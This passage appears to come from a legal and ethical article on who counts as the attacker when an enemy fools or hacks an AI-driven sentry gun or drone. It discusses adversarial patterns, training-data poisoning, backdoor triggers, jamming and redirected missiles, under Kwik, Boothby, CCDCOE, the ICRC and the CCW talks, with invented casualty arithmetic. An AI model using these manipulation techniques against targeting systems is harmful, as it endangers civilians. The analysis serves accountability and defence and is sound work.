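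The experts reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons with "human-like reasoning", and knew of no such weapons. But the rule also covers remotely piloted and highly automated weapons, so it would apply to the sentry gun whether it is called autonomous or highly automated.

The commentary on the rule also covers hackers who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it. Such a hacker is responsible for the consequences if they knowingly or intentionally make the weapon strike a target or category of targets they have chosen, or if they intend it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. When the interference *foreseeably* makes the other side's attacks indiscriminate, the experts conclude only that it probably conflicts with Articles 57(1) and 58(c), which apply to both sides whether or not they are attacking.

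Kwik infers that the deployer is still the attacker when the enemy merely foresees the harm, since the experts cite none of the articles that bind attackers. Their phrase "the adverse party's attack(s)" supports this. But the passage is awkwardly drafted, because it applies "in the circumstances described" in the previous passage, which concerns a hacker who *intends* indiscriminate attacks. If it is read literally, the experts are giving a milder verdict on someone they had just held fully responsible, so Kwik's reading makes better sense.

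If two sides fight for control of a weapon and it crashes and harms civilians, the experts write, responsibility "may be impossible to attribute to either of them". They come close to conceding a responsibility gap, even though both sides were trying to steer the weapon.

The rule is about hackers, so it applies to the bag version only by analogy. The enemy's agents never enter the gun's systems, but they do choose a category of target, which is anyone who carries one of their bags.

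### Boothby's parry

Some defenders only want an incoming weapon to miss. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, calls this a parry. Kwik quotes him as saying that a parry "involves a redirection of the violence … away from its intended object". Boothby argues that parrying isn't an attack, because the defender hasn't taken over the weapon's direction in order to use it.

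Boothby returned to the subject, more tentatively, in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). If a state takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm, there is a strong argument that the state has become the attacker. If it merely deflects the missile, without aiming it at anything else, it may be difficult to call this an attack, and the state that fired it would remain the violent party. Boothby leaves the many cases in between unresolved.

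The idea is appealing when the defender has no time to think. If someone throws a grenade and the intended victim knocks it aside, the thrower is the attacker. The idea is less appealing if the victim can see a playground on that side and a wall on the other. Both are parries, since the victim doesn't want to hit the children, but in the second case we would want the victim to consider where the grenade will land.

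### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik also focuses on the enemy's state of mind but gives more weight to what the enemy knows than to what it wants. The framework sorts enemy tricks into five strategies.

In a *military false positive*, the enemy makes the weapon strike the deployer's own troops or equipment. This is always an attack, because its purpose is violence. The enemy must therefore check that the people or objects the weapon will strike are lawful targets, consider how many civilians are nearby, and take feasible precautions. For example, it could show the trigger only when few civilians are around.

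A *civilian false positive* is also always an attack, and it is unlawful because the enemy breaks Article 51(2)'s ban on attacking civilians. The enemy may be committing a war crime. In the Lieber Institute article, Kwik puts the turtle figurines in this category and describes the enemy as attacking "via" the deployer's sentry guns.

In an *agnostic false positive*, the enemy wants the weapon to waste its fire and doesn't care what it hits. Suppose a pattern makes a drone detect tanks that aren't there. In an open field the drone will probably hit grass, but in a town some shots will probably hit people. Kwik concludes that the trick is an attack if the enemy can reasonably foresee the harm, even if the enemy can't tell whether soldiers or civilians will suffer it.

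An enemy causes a *false negative* when it makes the weapon overlook something, for example by having soldiers wear a pattern that hides them. Kwik doesn't class this as an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. A broader reading of "attack" would include serious interference with the deployer's military capacity. Even then, the enemy would have little trouble taking precautions, since hiding its own soldiers adds little danger for civilians.

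The last strategy is *random drop*, which lowers the weapon's accuracy without steering it towards any particular error. One example is smoke that blinds a guided bomb. The enemy may hope that the deployer loses faith in the weapon and withdraws it. Kwik again asks whether the enemy can foresee the harm. If a weapon protects convoys by shooting at ambushers, and the interference makes it less accurate in towns, the enemy should expect it to shoot civilians. But when the enemy interferes with a swarm of drones that coordinate among themselves, perhaps neither side could predict the result even if it tried. Kwik admits that in such cases it is hard to determine under the framework who should bear primary responsibility.

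### When the enemy foresees the harm but doesn't want it

If an enemy foresees that its trick will make a weapon strike indiscriminately but doesn't intend that result, the Oslo Manual leaves the attacker's duties with the deployer, while Kwik gives them to the enemy. Kwik argues that people often can't perceive these tricks, so even a very careful deployer may not discover one until the weapon fires. If the law gives the duties only to a side that can't know they are needed, nobody will carry them out.

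This argument is strongest for printed patterns and hidden triggers, and weaker for lasers or jamming, which the deployer may notice within seconds. A deployer who sees the camera feed go white can switch the gun off, but the fighters holding the laser can't. The fighters can still decide not to dazzle the gun on market day, and giving them a duty to consider this does not reduce the deployer's duty to switch it off.

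Kwik's historical example of an agnostic false positive, the false reports that led Germany to bomb British neighbourhoods, is awkward for this approach. The British planners could presumably foresee that the bombs would land on somebody. If so, the test seems to make Britain an attacker of its own people, when most of us would say that Germany attacked them. Kwik might reply that being an attacker in this sense mainly means that the planners must consider who lives where the bombs will fall, which they ought to have done anyway. That seems right, but this use of "attack" is far from the ordinary one.

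Lawyers would also have to prove what the enemy knew. Boothby concedes that intent is hard to establish, and Kwik accepts that evidence may be missing, classified or deliberately concealed. A court could infer some of the enemy's knowledge and intent from the technique. For example, an enemy who uses a backdoor controls the error so closely that it almost certainly wanted the result. The deployer needs to keep good records, because often no one else can examine the weapon afterwards. Kwik's main aim, though, is to guide combatants who want to obey the law and need to know their duties before they act.

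### Why backdoors count more readily than poisoning

An enemy who corrupts training data may wait weeks or months for the result, and usually doesn't know where the deployer will use the weapon. In Kwik's example, the enemy makes a weapon's model more likely to fire, and the deployer plans to use the weapon the following month. The deployer will decide whether, where and how to use it. Kwik considers the harm too abstract to count as foreseeable, and thinks it is unreasonable to expect the enemy to weigh civilian deaths in missions that nobody has planned yet. The enemy may still have breached its duty of constant care. The delay also gives the deployer time to check the model.

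A backdoor removes most of this uncertainty because the enemy can check who is there before showing the trigger. Kwik therefore considers backdoors the most likely of these techniques to qualify as attacks.

The poisoning version of the market example is an exception to this pattern. The enemy relabelled the handcarts weeks in advance, but it knew which road the gun watched and it wanted shoppers to die. Under Kwik's framework, that purpose is enough to make it an attack, however long the delay. It is less clear when the attack takes place. If it begins with the relabelling, the enemy has attacked even if the deployer scraps the model the next day. An attack that fails or is intercepted is still an attack, so this conclusion is not absurd, but it applies the word to several weeks in which nothing violent happens.

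### Redirected missiles

CCDCOE tests the definition on missiles that change course in flight. In one case, the deployer fires at a military target, and the enemy judges that the strike will kill and injure civilians. The enemy hacks the missile and sends it back into a civilian neighbourhood in the deployer's country. CCDCOE concludes that redirecting the missile is a new attack, because the enemy chose to use force whose effects on the other side were at least clearly foreseeable.

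The enemy could object that it *had* to turn the missile away because Article 58(c) requires it to protect its own civilians. People have usually taken this duty to mean preparations such as building shelters, but CCDCOE accepts that it may extend to stopping a missile in flight. But the duty covers only what is feasible, and CCDCOE argues that an unlawful act doesn't count as feasible, so the enemy may turn the missile away but not onto other people's homes. The argument comes from van Benthem's *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021).

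In another case, both sides struggle for control of the missile, and it crashes in a neighbourhood on the enemy's territory. Investigators can't tell who was steering at the last moment when someone could have prevented the crash. The Oslo experts doubted that anyone could assign responsibility, but CCDCOE finds grounds to blame both sides. It holds that the deployer attacked when it launched the missile, but that the enemy didn't attack by hacking it, because violence on the enemy's own territory isn't "against the adversary". The enemy still bears some of the responsibility if it could predict that a struggle would put its own people in more danger. CCDCOE also thinks the enemy violated those people's right to life under human rights law by hacking a missile in flight without making sure that it could control the missile.

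In another case, the deployer relies on careless intelligence and aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood, believing the target is military. The enemy also believes the target is military. It hacks the missile and steers it into the same neighbourhood so that it can accuse the deployer of a war crime. CCDCOE says the enemy's act isn't an attack, again because the victims are under the enemy's control, but that it clearly violates their right to life.

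The enemy's act may help the deployer's legal position. The redirection caused the civilian deaths, not the deployer's mistake, even though the missile would have hit civilians anyway. On one view of the duty to take precautions, a careless attacker breaches it only if the carelessness causes harm, so the deployer would not have breached it here. This is the closest the law of armed conflict comes to accepting that an intervening act relieves the first person of responsibility. However, CCDCOE doesn't firmly endorse this view, and it is hard to see why the deployer's duty to verify its target should depend on the enemy's wrongdoing.

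The phrase "against the adversary" could matter a great deal, because CCDCOE looks at which side controls the civilians. If an enemy turned the deployer's drone on civilians in territory that the enemy itself held, then by CCDCOE's reasoning the enemy would not legally have attacked them. The market shoppers live in a town that the deployer holds, so violence against them can count as violence against the adversary, even if they are the enemy's compatriots.

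### Jammed drones

Jamming is harder to classify than hacking a missile, because the jammer doesn't choose where the weapon goes. In *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy say jamming generally isn't an attack because its effects are temporary and destroy nothing. It becomes one if the jammer intends death or destruction, for example by making aircraft collide. They consider it debatable whether jamming is an attack if the jammer foresees a collision but doesn't intend it. They are similarly unsure about blinding a satellite with a laser, which may or may not damage its sensors.

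Maxime Nijs of Ghent University takes a firmer position in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). In Nijs's example, the deployer fires satellite-guided explosive drones at the enemy's military headquarters. The enemy jams the signals over a wide area, and one drone hits a block of flats. Nijs concludes that the deployer hasn't broken the rule of distinction, because it aimed at a military target, but that the enemy has carried out an attack, because it could expect at least some of the drones to crash and be destroyed.

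Nijs rejects Boothby's parry argument because, if foreseeable harm makes an operation an attack, it doesn't matter that the jammer can't control where the drones come down.

The enemy's attack may still be lawful, because its target is the drones, which are military objects, and the deaths in the flats are incidental. But the enemy must weigh those deaths against the benefit of stopping the drones, and consider a safer method, such as shooting them down, if one is available. It may not know whether the drones have a backup way to navigate, and the less certain it is that jamming will work, the less civilian harm it can justify. Nijs would judge the enemy differently if it had used false signals to steer the drones into civilian buildings, because then it would have chosen civilians as its target. An article in Just Security on Ukrainian drones that strayed into NATO airspace also considers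 deliberate and unintended diversion separately.

Nijs and CCDCOE seem to disagree about whether a defender carries out an attack when its interference brings an enemy weapon down on the defender's own people. CCDCOE says it doesn't, because the force isn't directed at the adversary. Nijs says it does, because the drones belong to the adversary and the damage to the flats is incidental. Nijs's approach protects the residents better, since it requires the defender to weigh their lives before it starts jamming.

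This view gives civilians less protection from the deployer. Nijs thinks the deployer must allow for jamming when it estimates the military advantage, since drones that are likely to miss are worth less. But on Nijs's view it need not count the civilians whom jammed drones may kill, because those deaths count as part of the enemy's attack. Nijs compares them to deaths from falling debris when the enemy shoots a drone down. A deployer could then fire at a headquarters in a crowded city, knowing that jamming will scatter its drones over the surrounding streets, and leave the resulting civilian deaths out of its calculation.

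This conclusion doesn't follow from calling the jamming an attack. Nijs cites the view that an attacker may ignore harm attributable to someone else's conduct, unless the harm results from the physical effects of the attack itself. An explosion in a block of flats from a warhead the deployer launched looks like such an effect. There is also no rule that only one side can be attacking. When the enemy sends a missile back, CCDCOE treats the enemy's act as a new attack without denying that the deployer's launch was also an attack. If the deployer and the jammer are both attacking, both should take the people in the flats into account. This fits the ICRC's view that commanders must assess every strike their weapon could make, whatever triggers it.

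### What the deployer still owes

Even if the enemy is the only attacker, the deployer keeps the duty of constant care and the duty to protect civilians under its control. Kwik takes these to mean that the deployer must make its weapons resistant to manipulation, monitor them and step in if they become dangerous. If the commander sees the gun shooting people who are carrying shopping bags, the commander must switch it off, even if the enemy printed the bags. If hackers have locked the commander out, the commander might have to cut the power or warn people to leave the road.

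The same duties apply before anything goes wrong. Nijs suggests giving drones that may face jamming a second way to navigate, and argues that a deployer who knows about the jamming and takes no feasible steps against it could itself be attacking indiscriminately. CCDCOE thinks precautions in attack should include protecting a missile's controls from hackers as far as is realistic, though it concedes that states haven't yet explicitly accepted such a duty. According to the Oslo experts, everyone involved in an operation, including those who prepared the software or loaded the data, must help keep it lawful to the extent of their role.

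Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations don't release the other from its obligations towards civilians. The usual example is human shields. If an army unlawfully surrounds its depot with civilians, the other side must still count the expected civilian deaths and call off the attack if they would be excessive. It can't go ahead and blame the excess deaths on the side that put the civilians there, because the duty protects the civilians, who have done nothing to lose that protection. In the same way, the deployer must keep taking care even though the enemy has broken the law by printing the bags.

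The comparison is limited because an attacker who faces human shields usually knows they are there, while the commander in the bag version doesn't know about the pattern. Kwik therefore holds the deployer responsible only for tricks it could foresee and identify. That may excuse the commander on the first market day, but it doesn't excuse a commander who switches the gun on again without a remedy after people have died and investigators have found the pattern.

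### Whether fooling a machine can be perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means making the adversary believe that the law requires them to protect someone, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is a standard example. Ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful if they break no other rule.

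Suppose soldiers wear sunglasses that make a gun's model classify them as Red Cross staff, then walk up to its crew and shoot them. The soldiers deceived the model but no person. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, hackers pose as a medical provider to a commander's insulin pump and kill the commander with an overdose. Experts disagree about whether deceiving only a device is perfidy. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought it was enough in a similar case.

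Sean Price, writing in the Harvard National Security Journal, sides with the minority. Price argues that "confidence" means human trust, that computers have no beliefs about legal protection, and that the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refers to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price also points out that software in cyberspace has little except civilian code to hide among, so a wider rule could outlaw ordinary concealment. Kwik also prefers a rule that requires a human to have been deceived, and notes that the enemy may not know which label its sunglasses produce and may see only that the gun doesn't fire.

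The textual argument is strong, but it has an awkward consequence. As an army hands more decisions to machines, the enemy has fewer people to deceive, so the ban on perfidy protects that army's soldiers less.

None of the market versions is perfidy on either view. Perfidy involves making a fighter look protected, but the bags and the forged message to the guard make protected people look like fighters. Kwik adds that making a model detect imaginary civilians around a depot probably isn't human shielding either, because it puts no real civilians in danger.

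### The market versions compared

The table shows whether the enemy would count as an attacker in each version. The answer for the bags is Kwik's, and the others are inferences from the general tests.

| Version | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik | Foreseeable harm (CCDCOE, Nijs) | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bag | Yes, if choosing a category of victims is enough control | Probably, for the same reason | Yes, because the enemy wants civilians to die | Yes | Only about the reason |
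| Blinding | No, though it may breach constant care if the enemy foresaw the shooting | No, it is a parry | Only if the enemy could reasonably foresee the shooting | Only if the enemy could foresee the shooting or damage to the cameras | Yes, if the harm was foreseeable |
| Poisoning | Yes, if relabelling pictures is enough control | Unclear | Yes, because of its purpose | Yes, if the enemy could foresee the deaths weeks ahead | Possibly, about the delay |
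| Guard | The rule covers weapons, not soldiers | The parry covers weapons, not soldiers | The framework covers AI systems, not soldiers | Probably | Unsettled |

Whether the enemy's act counts as an attack matters least when the enemy wants the shoppers dead. Article 48 requires each side to direct all its operations only against military objectives, so relabelling the handcarts to get shoppers killed is unlawful even if it isn't an attack. The classification matters most in the blinding version, where the fighters don't want to hurt anyone. If their act is an attack, they must consider whether getting past the gun is worth the danger to people on the road, and whether they could wait until the market closes. If it isn't an attack, the duty of constant care may still require some thought for the shoppers, but not that comparison.

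The guard version is unsettled because these lawyers were writing about machines. Traditionally, a bomb that misses because of a deception is still an attack by the side that dropped it, and the same would apply to a soldier who acts on a forged order. Kwik imagines a tank crew that obeys a suspicious radio message to fire on its own side and kills several people at a market. Kwik writes that we would blame the crew's stupidity rather than accuse the enemy of neglecting its precautions. But the guard in the market example received a convincing message, and whoever wrote it wanted civilians to die. If the bags are an attack because the violence was foreseeable, it is hard to explain why the message isn't one too, unless a soldier's decision to fire matters legally in a way that a model's output doesn't.

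## Fielding a manipulable weapon as a wrong in itself

Suppose the sentry gun stands over the market road for a year with the factory password still on its control link, and the deployer takes it down before any hacker tries the password. Nobody has died, so there is no intervening act to argue about and nobody to compensate. The deployer has still wronged the shoppers, much as a drunk driver who gets home safely has wronged everyone else on the road.

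The complaint is about the risk that the deployer took when it fielded the gun:

1. Fielding the weapon exposed civilians to the risk that an enemy would turn it on them.
2. The deployer knew of this risk or should have known.
3. The deployer could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost, or the weapon's benefits were too small to justify it.
4. Exposing people to an unjustified risk of death wrongs them, whether or not they die.
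5. So the deployer wronged these civilians when it fielded the weapon.

The wrong of culpable fielding is complete before any enemy acts. None of the premises concerns anything the enemy did, so Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't affect the argument. But the argument doesn't establish who is responsible for the twelve deaths if hackers do intervene.

The shoppers could have demanded a better password on the first morning, before anyone knew whether they would be harmed, and the deployer would have had no good answer. This counts against rejecting premise 4 on the ground that a risk that comes to nothing leaves everyone as they were. If only outcomes mattered, one of two commanders with identical guns and passwords could have acted worse than the other just because a hacker targeted his gun. Premise 3 is harder to establish, since every weapon carries some risk of this kind and armies can't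 remove all of it.

### A weapon that nobody may field

The broadest charge is that a manipulable weapon is indiscriminate by nature, so no army may use it anywhere. Customary law bans weapons that users can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC, a weapon passes this test only if users can comply with the law in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Enemy interference is a normal circumstance of war, so one could argue that any weapon an enemy can turn on civilians fails the test.

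That would condemn far too many weapons. Enemies can spoof satellite-guided bombs and hide targets from laser-guided ones with smoke, but few people think such bombs are illegal everywhere. The ICRC uses these bombs as a comparison and concludes more modestly that a user must understand the guidance system to judge whether the bomb can lawfully be used against a particular countermeasure. The sweeping charge is plausible for a weapon that any competent enemy could steer at will, such as a fleet of guns that share a password nobody can change, but much less so for a gun that a printed pattern occasionally fools.

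The separate ban on indiscriminate *attacks* depends on the circumstances of each use. Under the ICRC's strict reading, an attack is indiscriminate if the user activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. Taken literally, this would rule out every weapon with a trained model, because nobody can list all the patterns that might fool the model. The ICRC probably means something less demanding, since its proposed treaty rule requires only that a user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack won't be indiscriminate. A commander could meet that standard by knowing what kinds of object tend to fool the weapon and keeping it away from places where they are common.

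But this knowledge can go out of date without warning. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a malicious attack can abruptly make a predictable and explainable system unpredictable and unexplainable. A good test record is therefore evidence of how the gun behaves when nobody is trying to fool it, but the commander needs to know how it behaves under attack.

### A weapon fielded without due care

A critic can accept that armies may use sentry guns and still object that this deployer took too little care. Two articles of Additional Protocol I are the main legal basis for this objection.

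Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says that reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful when used in the normal or expected manner and circumstances. They need not anticipate every way the deployer's own soldiers might misuse it. But the deployer expects the enemy to try to manipulate the weapon, so a review is incomplete if it tests the weapon only on people who are not trying to deceive it.

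The article is weak in practice because states review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results. People who live near a weapon therefore can't find out whether anyone tried to deceive it before it was fielded.

Article 57 imposes a duty of constant care and a duty to take precautions in attack. Kwik takes the duty of constant care to require resistance to manipulation. On precautions, the ICRC adds that technical safeguards, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, don't satisfy the duty by themselves. It also says that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a remotely operated gun would protect the depot equally well and let a person look at each target first, the law may require the deployer to use that gun instead.

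Boothby's standard requires a system to withstand known interference. This avoids demanding the impossible, but it leaves open who has to know about the interference. An army can hardly plead ignorance of the turtle experiment because nobody in its procurement office had read about it.

### A weapon kept in use after warning signs

A deployer may be blameless when it fields a gun but culpable a month later, even if the gun and its location haven't changed. Under Article 57(2)(b), those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC infers from this continuing duty that instructions issued in advance are never enough on their own.

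The signs of manipulation will usually be ambiguous. The gun might swing round to follow people with shopping bags but hold its fire, or an access log might show that a stranger opened the stored footage. But a commander doesn't need to know whether an enemy or a software fault caused the gun's behaviour, because either is a reason to switch it off while someone investigates. The investigation in Kwik's fictional massacre took weeks, and leaving the guns on until it ended would have been a new wrong, whatever the investigators found.

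However, if a commander switches the gun off whenever it behaves oddly, the enemy can disable it just by making it behave oddly. Whether the commander should switch it off depends on what else can protect the depot in the meantime. If a squad of soldiers is nearby, the commander has little excuse for leaving a suspect gun on.

### What states have agreed

In 2019 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN holds talks on autonomous weapons, endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including cyber-security against hacking and data spoofing. The principles aren't binding, and a state could comply with this one by considering the danger carefully and then fielding the weapon anyway.

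The later GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 doesn't mention hacking or spoofing. It calls on states to prevent unintended bias, including in data sets, and to guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An enemy who relabels handcarts also biases a data set, but on purpose. Other parts of the draft apply to manipulation without naming it. It bans the use of weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and calls for timely deactivation and for tests that include realistic simulations. It also requires states to have effective ways to investigate possible violations.

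According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a further draft in July 2026 called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting. A test range where nobody tries to deceive the weapon is hardly realistic, so one can derive a duty to test against manipulation from this wording. The ICRC supported the draft but still wanted a ban on weapons that target people, which would have ruled out the sentry gun however well the deployer hardened it.

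People who wanted binding rules said the final report adopted in September was weaker. Human Rights Watch says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report doesn't fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards. A deployer who shares that view will look to existing law for its duties.

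States then met in Geneva in November for the convention's review conference. By the middle of the week, 98 of them supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), who clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were cut during the final night. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would bind anyone. Any single state can block a text that requires consensus, so a binding duty to make weapons resistant to manipulation is unlikely to come from this forum soon.

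### The American directive

The most explicit rule on enemy countermeasures is an internal US Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning uses of force against people or things the operators didn't intend to hit.

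The directive's definition of failure lists cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures as causes, alongside human error and faulty code. By this definition, the sentry gun fails when a printed bag fools it, just as it would if a programmer had made a mistake. The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. An American officer therefore couldn't easily argue that enemy trickery was outside what the department had to prepare for.

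The directive binds the department's own staff and gives victims no right to sue. Senior officials must approve a weapon such as the sentry gun before development and again before fielding, but the department can waive this review when the military need is urgent, which is also when an army is most likely to cut its testing short.

### The argument for precaution

Amoroso and colleagues think better testing won't be enough. They claim that no patch is available for adversarial inputs or poisoning, and that attacks are cheap. In one experiment, researchers used a low-cost projector, a camera and a computer to change the lighting on a stop sign so slightly that people would hardly notice, and an AI system classified it as a 30 mph speed limit sign. Attackers can also query a trained model to extract information about its training data, then use what they learn to fool it.

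A human operator would not make these particular mistakes, so Amoroso and colleagues want to keep people as a "fail-safe". They argue for a high standard of human control because nobody knows how many more weaknesses researchers will find. Following the ICRC's earlier position, they would let machines advise on strikes against people but never carry them out alone. For other autonomous weapons, they would accept limits on targets, places and duration, and would add a duty to make best efforts to protect the weapon from attacks that exploit these weaknesses. They also favour weapons that automatically record each engagement, so that inspectors can check whether a person was really in control.

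The philosopher Michał Klincewicz reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by considering computer security. He argued that an autonomous weapon able to cope with the variety of a real battlefield would need very complex software, and that complex software contains security holes. Weapons sophisticated enough to comply with the law would therefore be dangerously easy to hack. Klincewicz thought this vulnerability outweighed one of the main arguments for such weapons, that machines don't disobey orders out of fear or anger.

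Klincewicz's argument applies most strongly to takeovers and less to printed bags, which don't exploit a hole in the code. Its strength also depends on the weapon's task. A system that shoots only at incoming missiles can use simpler software than a gun that monitors a market road, because it has much less to interpret.

How much a human fail-safe would help also depends on the kind of manipulation. In the bag version, an operator who looks at the camera picture will see a shopping bag, but one who sees only a box marked "rifle" may approve the shot. The same is true of the handcarts. In the blinding version, the operator would see a white screen and could hold fire. Hackers who have taken over the gun can bypass the operator. Amoroso and colleagues concede that an enemy can also feed the operator disinformation by attacking systems that only advise people. In the guard version, the enemy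 fools the person who is supposed to be the fail-safe.

### The reply that soldiers can be deceived too

Enemies have always deceived soldiers. If the possibility of deception made it wrong to field a weapon, it would also be wrong to post a human guard. A defender of autonomous weapons can therefore argue that the right test is whether the weapon puts civilians in more danger than whatever the army would use in its place.

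Amoroso and colleagues don't object to purely defensive systems that target objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, because these react faster than people can and so protect inhabited areas. An enemy might deceive an anti-missile system too, but they seem to accept that risk because the benefit is large and the targets are missiles. This is the kind of comparison the defender of the gun asks for.

They have a good answer to a cruder version of the reply, that autonomous weapons will one day statistically match or surpass conscientious soldiers. Even then, they argue, the weapons might make disastrous errors that a human operator could have prevented. So an autonomous gun should be compared with both a soldier and a gun whose operator must approve each shot, since an army can use either.

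Defenders of the gun face a more general problem, because deploying a weapon that does better than a soldier can still breach the duty to take feasible precautions if the deployer could have fielded a safer version.

### An invented example

All the figures that follow are invented. An army plans 100 missions with an autonomous weapon. There is a 10% chance on each mission that the enemy attempts manipulation, a 30% chance that an attempt succeeds, and four civilians die each time one does:

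expected deaths = 100 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 4 = 12

Hardening the weapon, say by adding a second kind of sensor and training its model on known tricks, would cut the enemy's success rate to 10%:

expected deaths = 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 4 = 4

Skipping the hardening therefore leads to eight more deaths on average. The deployer can work this out before the first mission, without knowing whether any enemy will try to manipulate the weapon. If the missions are independent of each other, the chance that at least one manipulation succeeds and kills people is 95% without hardening and 63% with it.

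By the same formula, the deployer could also save lives by leaving the model as it is and narrowing the weapon's field of fire. If a successful trick then killed one person instead of four, the expected toll would fall to three, slightly better than hardening achieves. So even if no patch can stop a model from making mistakes, an army can limit how many people a mistake can kill. The ICRC's proposed limits on where, when and for how long a weapon operates work in this way, whatever trick the enemy uses. The ICRC notes that a 1907 treaty on naval contact mines already required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

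| Invented case | Enemy's success rate | Deaths per success | Expected deaths in 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 30% | 4 | 12 |
| Hardening | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Narrower field of fire | 30% | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that soldiers on the same missions would kill ten civilians through error and deception together, and that the weapon would kill three through ordinary errors unrelated to the enemy. Including deaths from deception, the weapon would kill 15 civilians if unhardened and seven if hardened, so the comparative test favours fielding it only after the army has hardened it. If the soldiers would have killed 20, even the unhardened weapon would be an improvement, but eight more civilians would still die than if the army had hardened it.

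In practice, nobody knows the success rate, because the outdoor experiments described earlier only tested whether objects could be hidden. If the true rate could be anything from 1% to 60%, manipulation of the unhardened weapon would cause between 0.4 and 24 expected deaths, and the comparison with soldiers could favor either one. The precautionary argument is most convincing here. The people at risk didn't choose the weapon and can't test it, so it seems fair to require the army to produce the evidence and to keep the weapon away from civilians until it does.

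The figures also assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is more realistic for soldiers than for machines. If every weapon runs the same model, a pattern that works once will probably keep working. Suppose the 30% is the chance that the enemy's one pattern works at all, and that the enemy uses it ten times. There is then a 70% chance that nobody dies and a 30% chance that 40 people do. The expected toll is still 12, but if the deployer notices the enemy's first success straight away and withdraws every weapon until engineers have a fix, only four people die in the bad case, and the expected toll falls to 1.2. That is lower than the toll with hardening alone, so an army that uses one model across a fleet has a particularly strong duty to watch for the first failure and act on it.

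### Negligent or reckless?

Suppose the hardening costs as much as one spare radar and delays the missions by a week. An official who never asks whether an enemy could fool the weapon, and so never learns of the eight lives, is negligent. An official who has read the figures but skips the hardening to have the weapon ready for a parade is reckless. An official who tells the engineers not to put such figures in writing is much closer to the reckless one, because staying ignorant on purpose requires some idea of what there is to know.

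Fielding a weapon before hardening it against manipulation isn't always wrong. If hardening would take three months, and attacks on an unguarded town would kill 30 civilians in that time, fielding the weapon at once may be the better choice. The army would still have to show that it had no other option, such as posting soldiers or using the weapon only at night, when the road is empty. It would also have to harden the weapon as soon as it could, because it is excused for the delay only while the emergency lasts.

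In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer can't use it as a defence. They draw mostly on civil law and count autonomous weapons as AI agents. Weighing the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, they conclude that a responsible official couldn't authorise such an agent without measures to limit its authority and revoke it. They are also promoting their own technical system for doing this, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In the market example, if nobody could have known what the gun would do under attack, that was a reason not to switch it on beside a market.

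### If the weapon keeps learning

A test report describes the weapon on the day of the test. If the weapon keeps learning afterward, the enemy may be able to make the report wrong. For example, the enemy could stage misleading events in front of the hardened weapon's sensors, so that the 10% success rate rises by two percentage points after every ten missions and reaches 28% in the last ten. The average over all 100 missions would then be 19%, and the expected toll would be 7.6 deaths instead of the four implied by the test report.

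Learning can also work in the deployer's favour, since engineers can retrain a model on a trick that has just fooled it. But somebody has to check each new version before it can kill anyone. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. The sentry gun, which is retrained every month, could need up to twelve reviews a year. A weapon that updated itself after each engagement might need a new review every few minutes, faster than any legal department could complete one.

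An army under pressure will be tempted to treat the monthly review as a formality. Even a proper review can miss things, as the usual tests missed the handcarts in the poisoning version. An easy improvement would be to run each new model and the previous one on ordinary footage of the road and have someone check every object they label differently. A person would probably notice if the new model labeled a handcart as an armed man when the previous one had labeled it correctly. This wouldn't catch a backdoor, because the two models' labels would match until the trigger appeared.

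### Who owes which duty

"The deployer" covers many people, who know different things. Article 36 binds states, so a company that designs a weapon has no direct duty under it, though its contract and its country's own laws may require much the same care. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take the precautions in Article 57(2). The table divides the work accordingly, though it goes somewhat beyond what the law strictly requires, especially for the designer.

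| Who | Before the weapon enters use | While it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Looks for ways to fool the model, protects the training data, builds in a way to stop the weapon, and reports the weaknesses that remain | Warns users about new tricks and supplies fixes |
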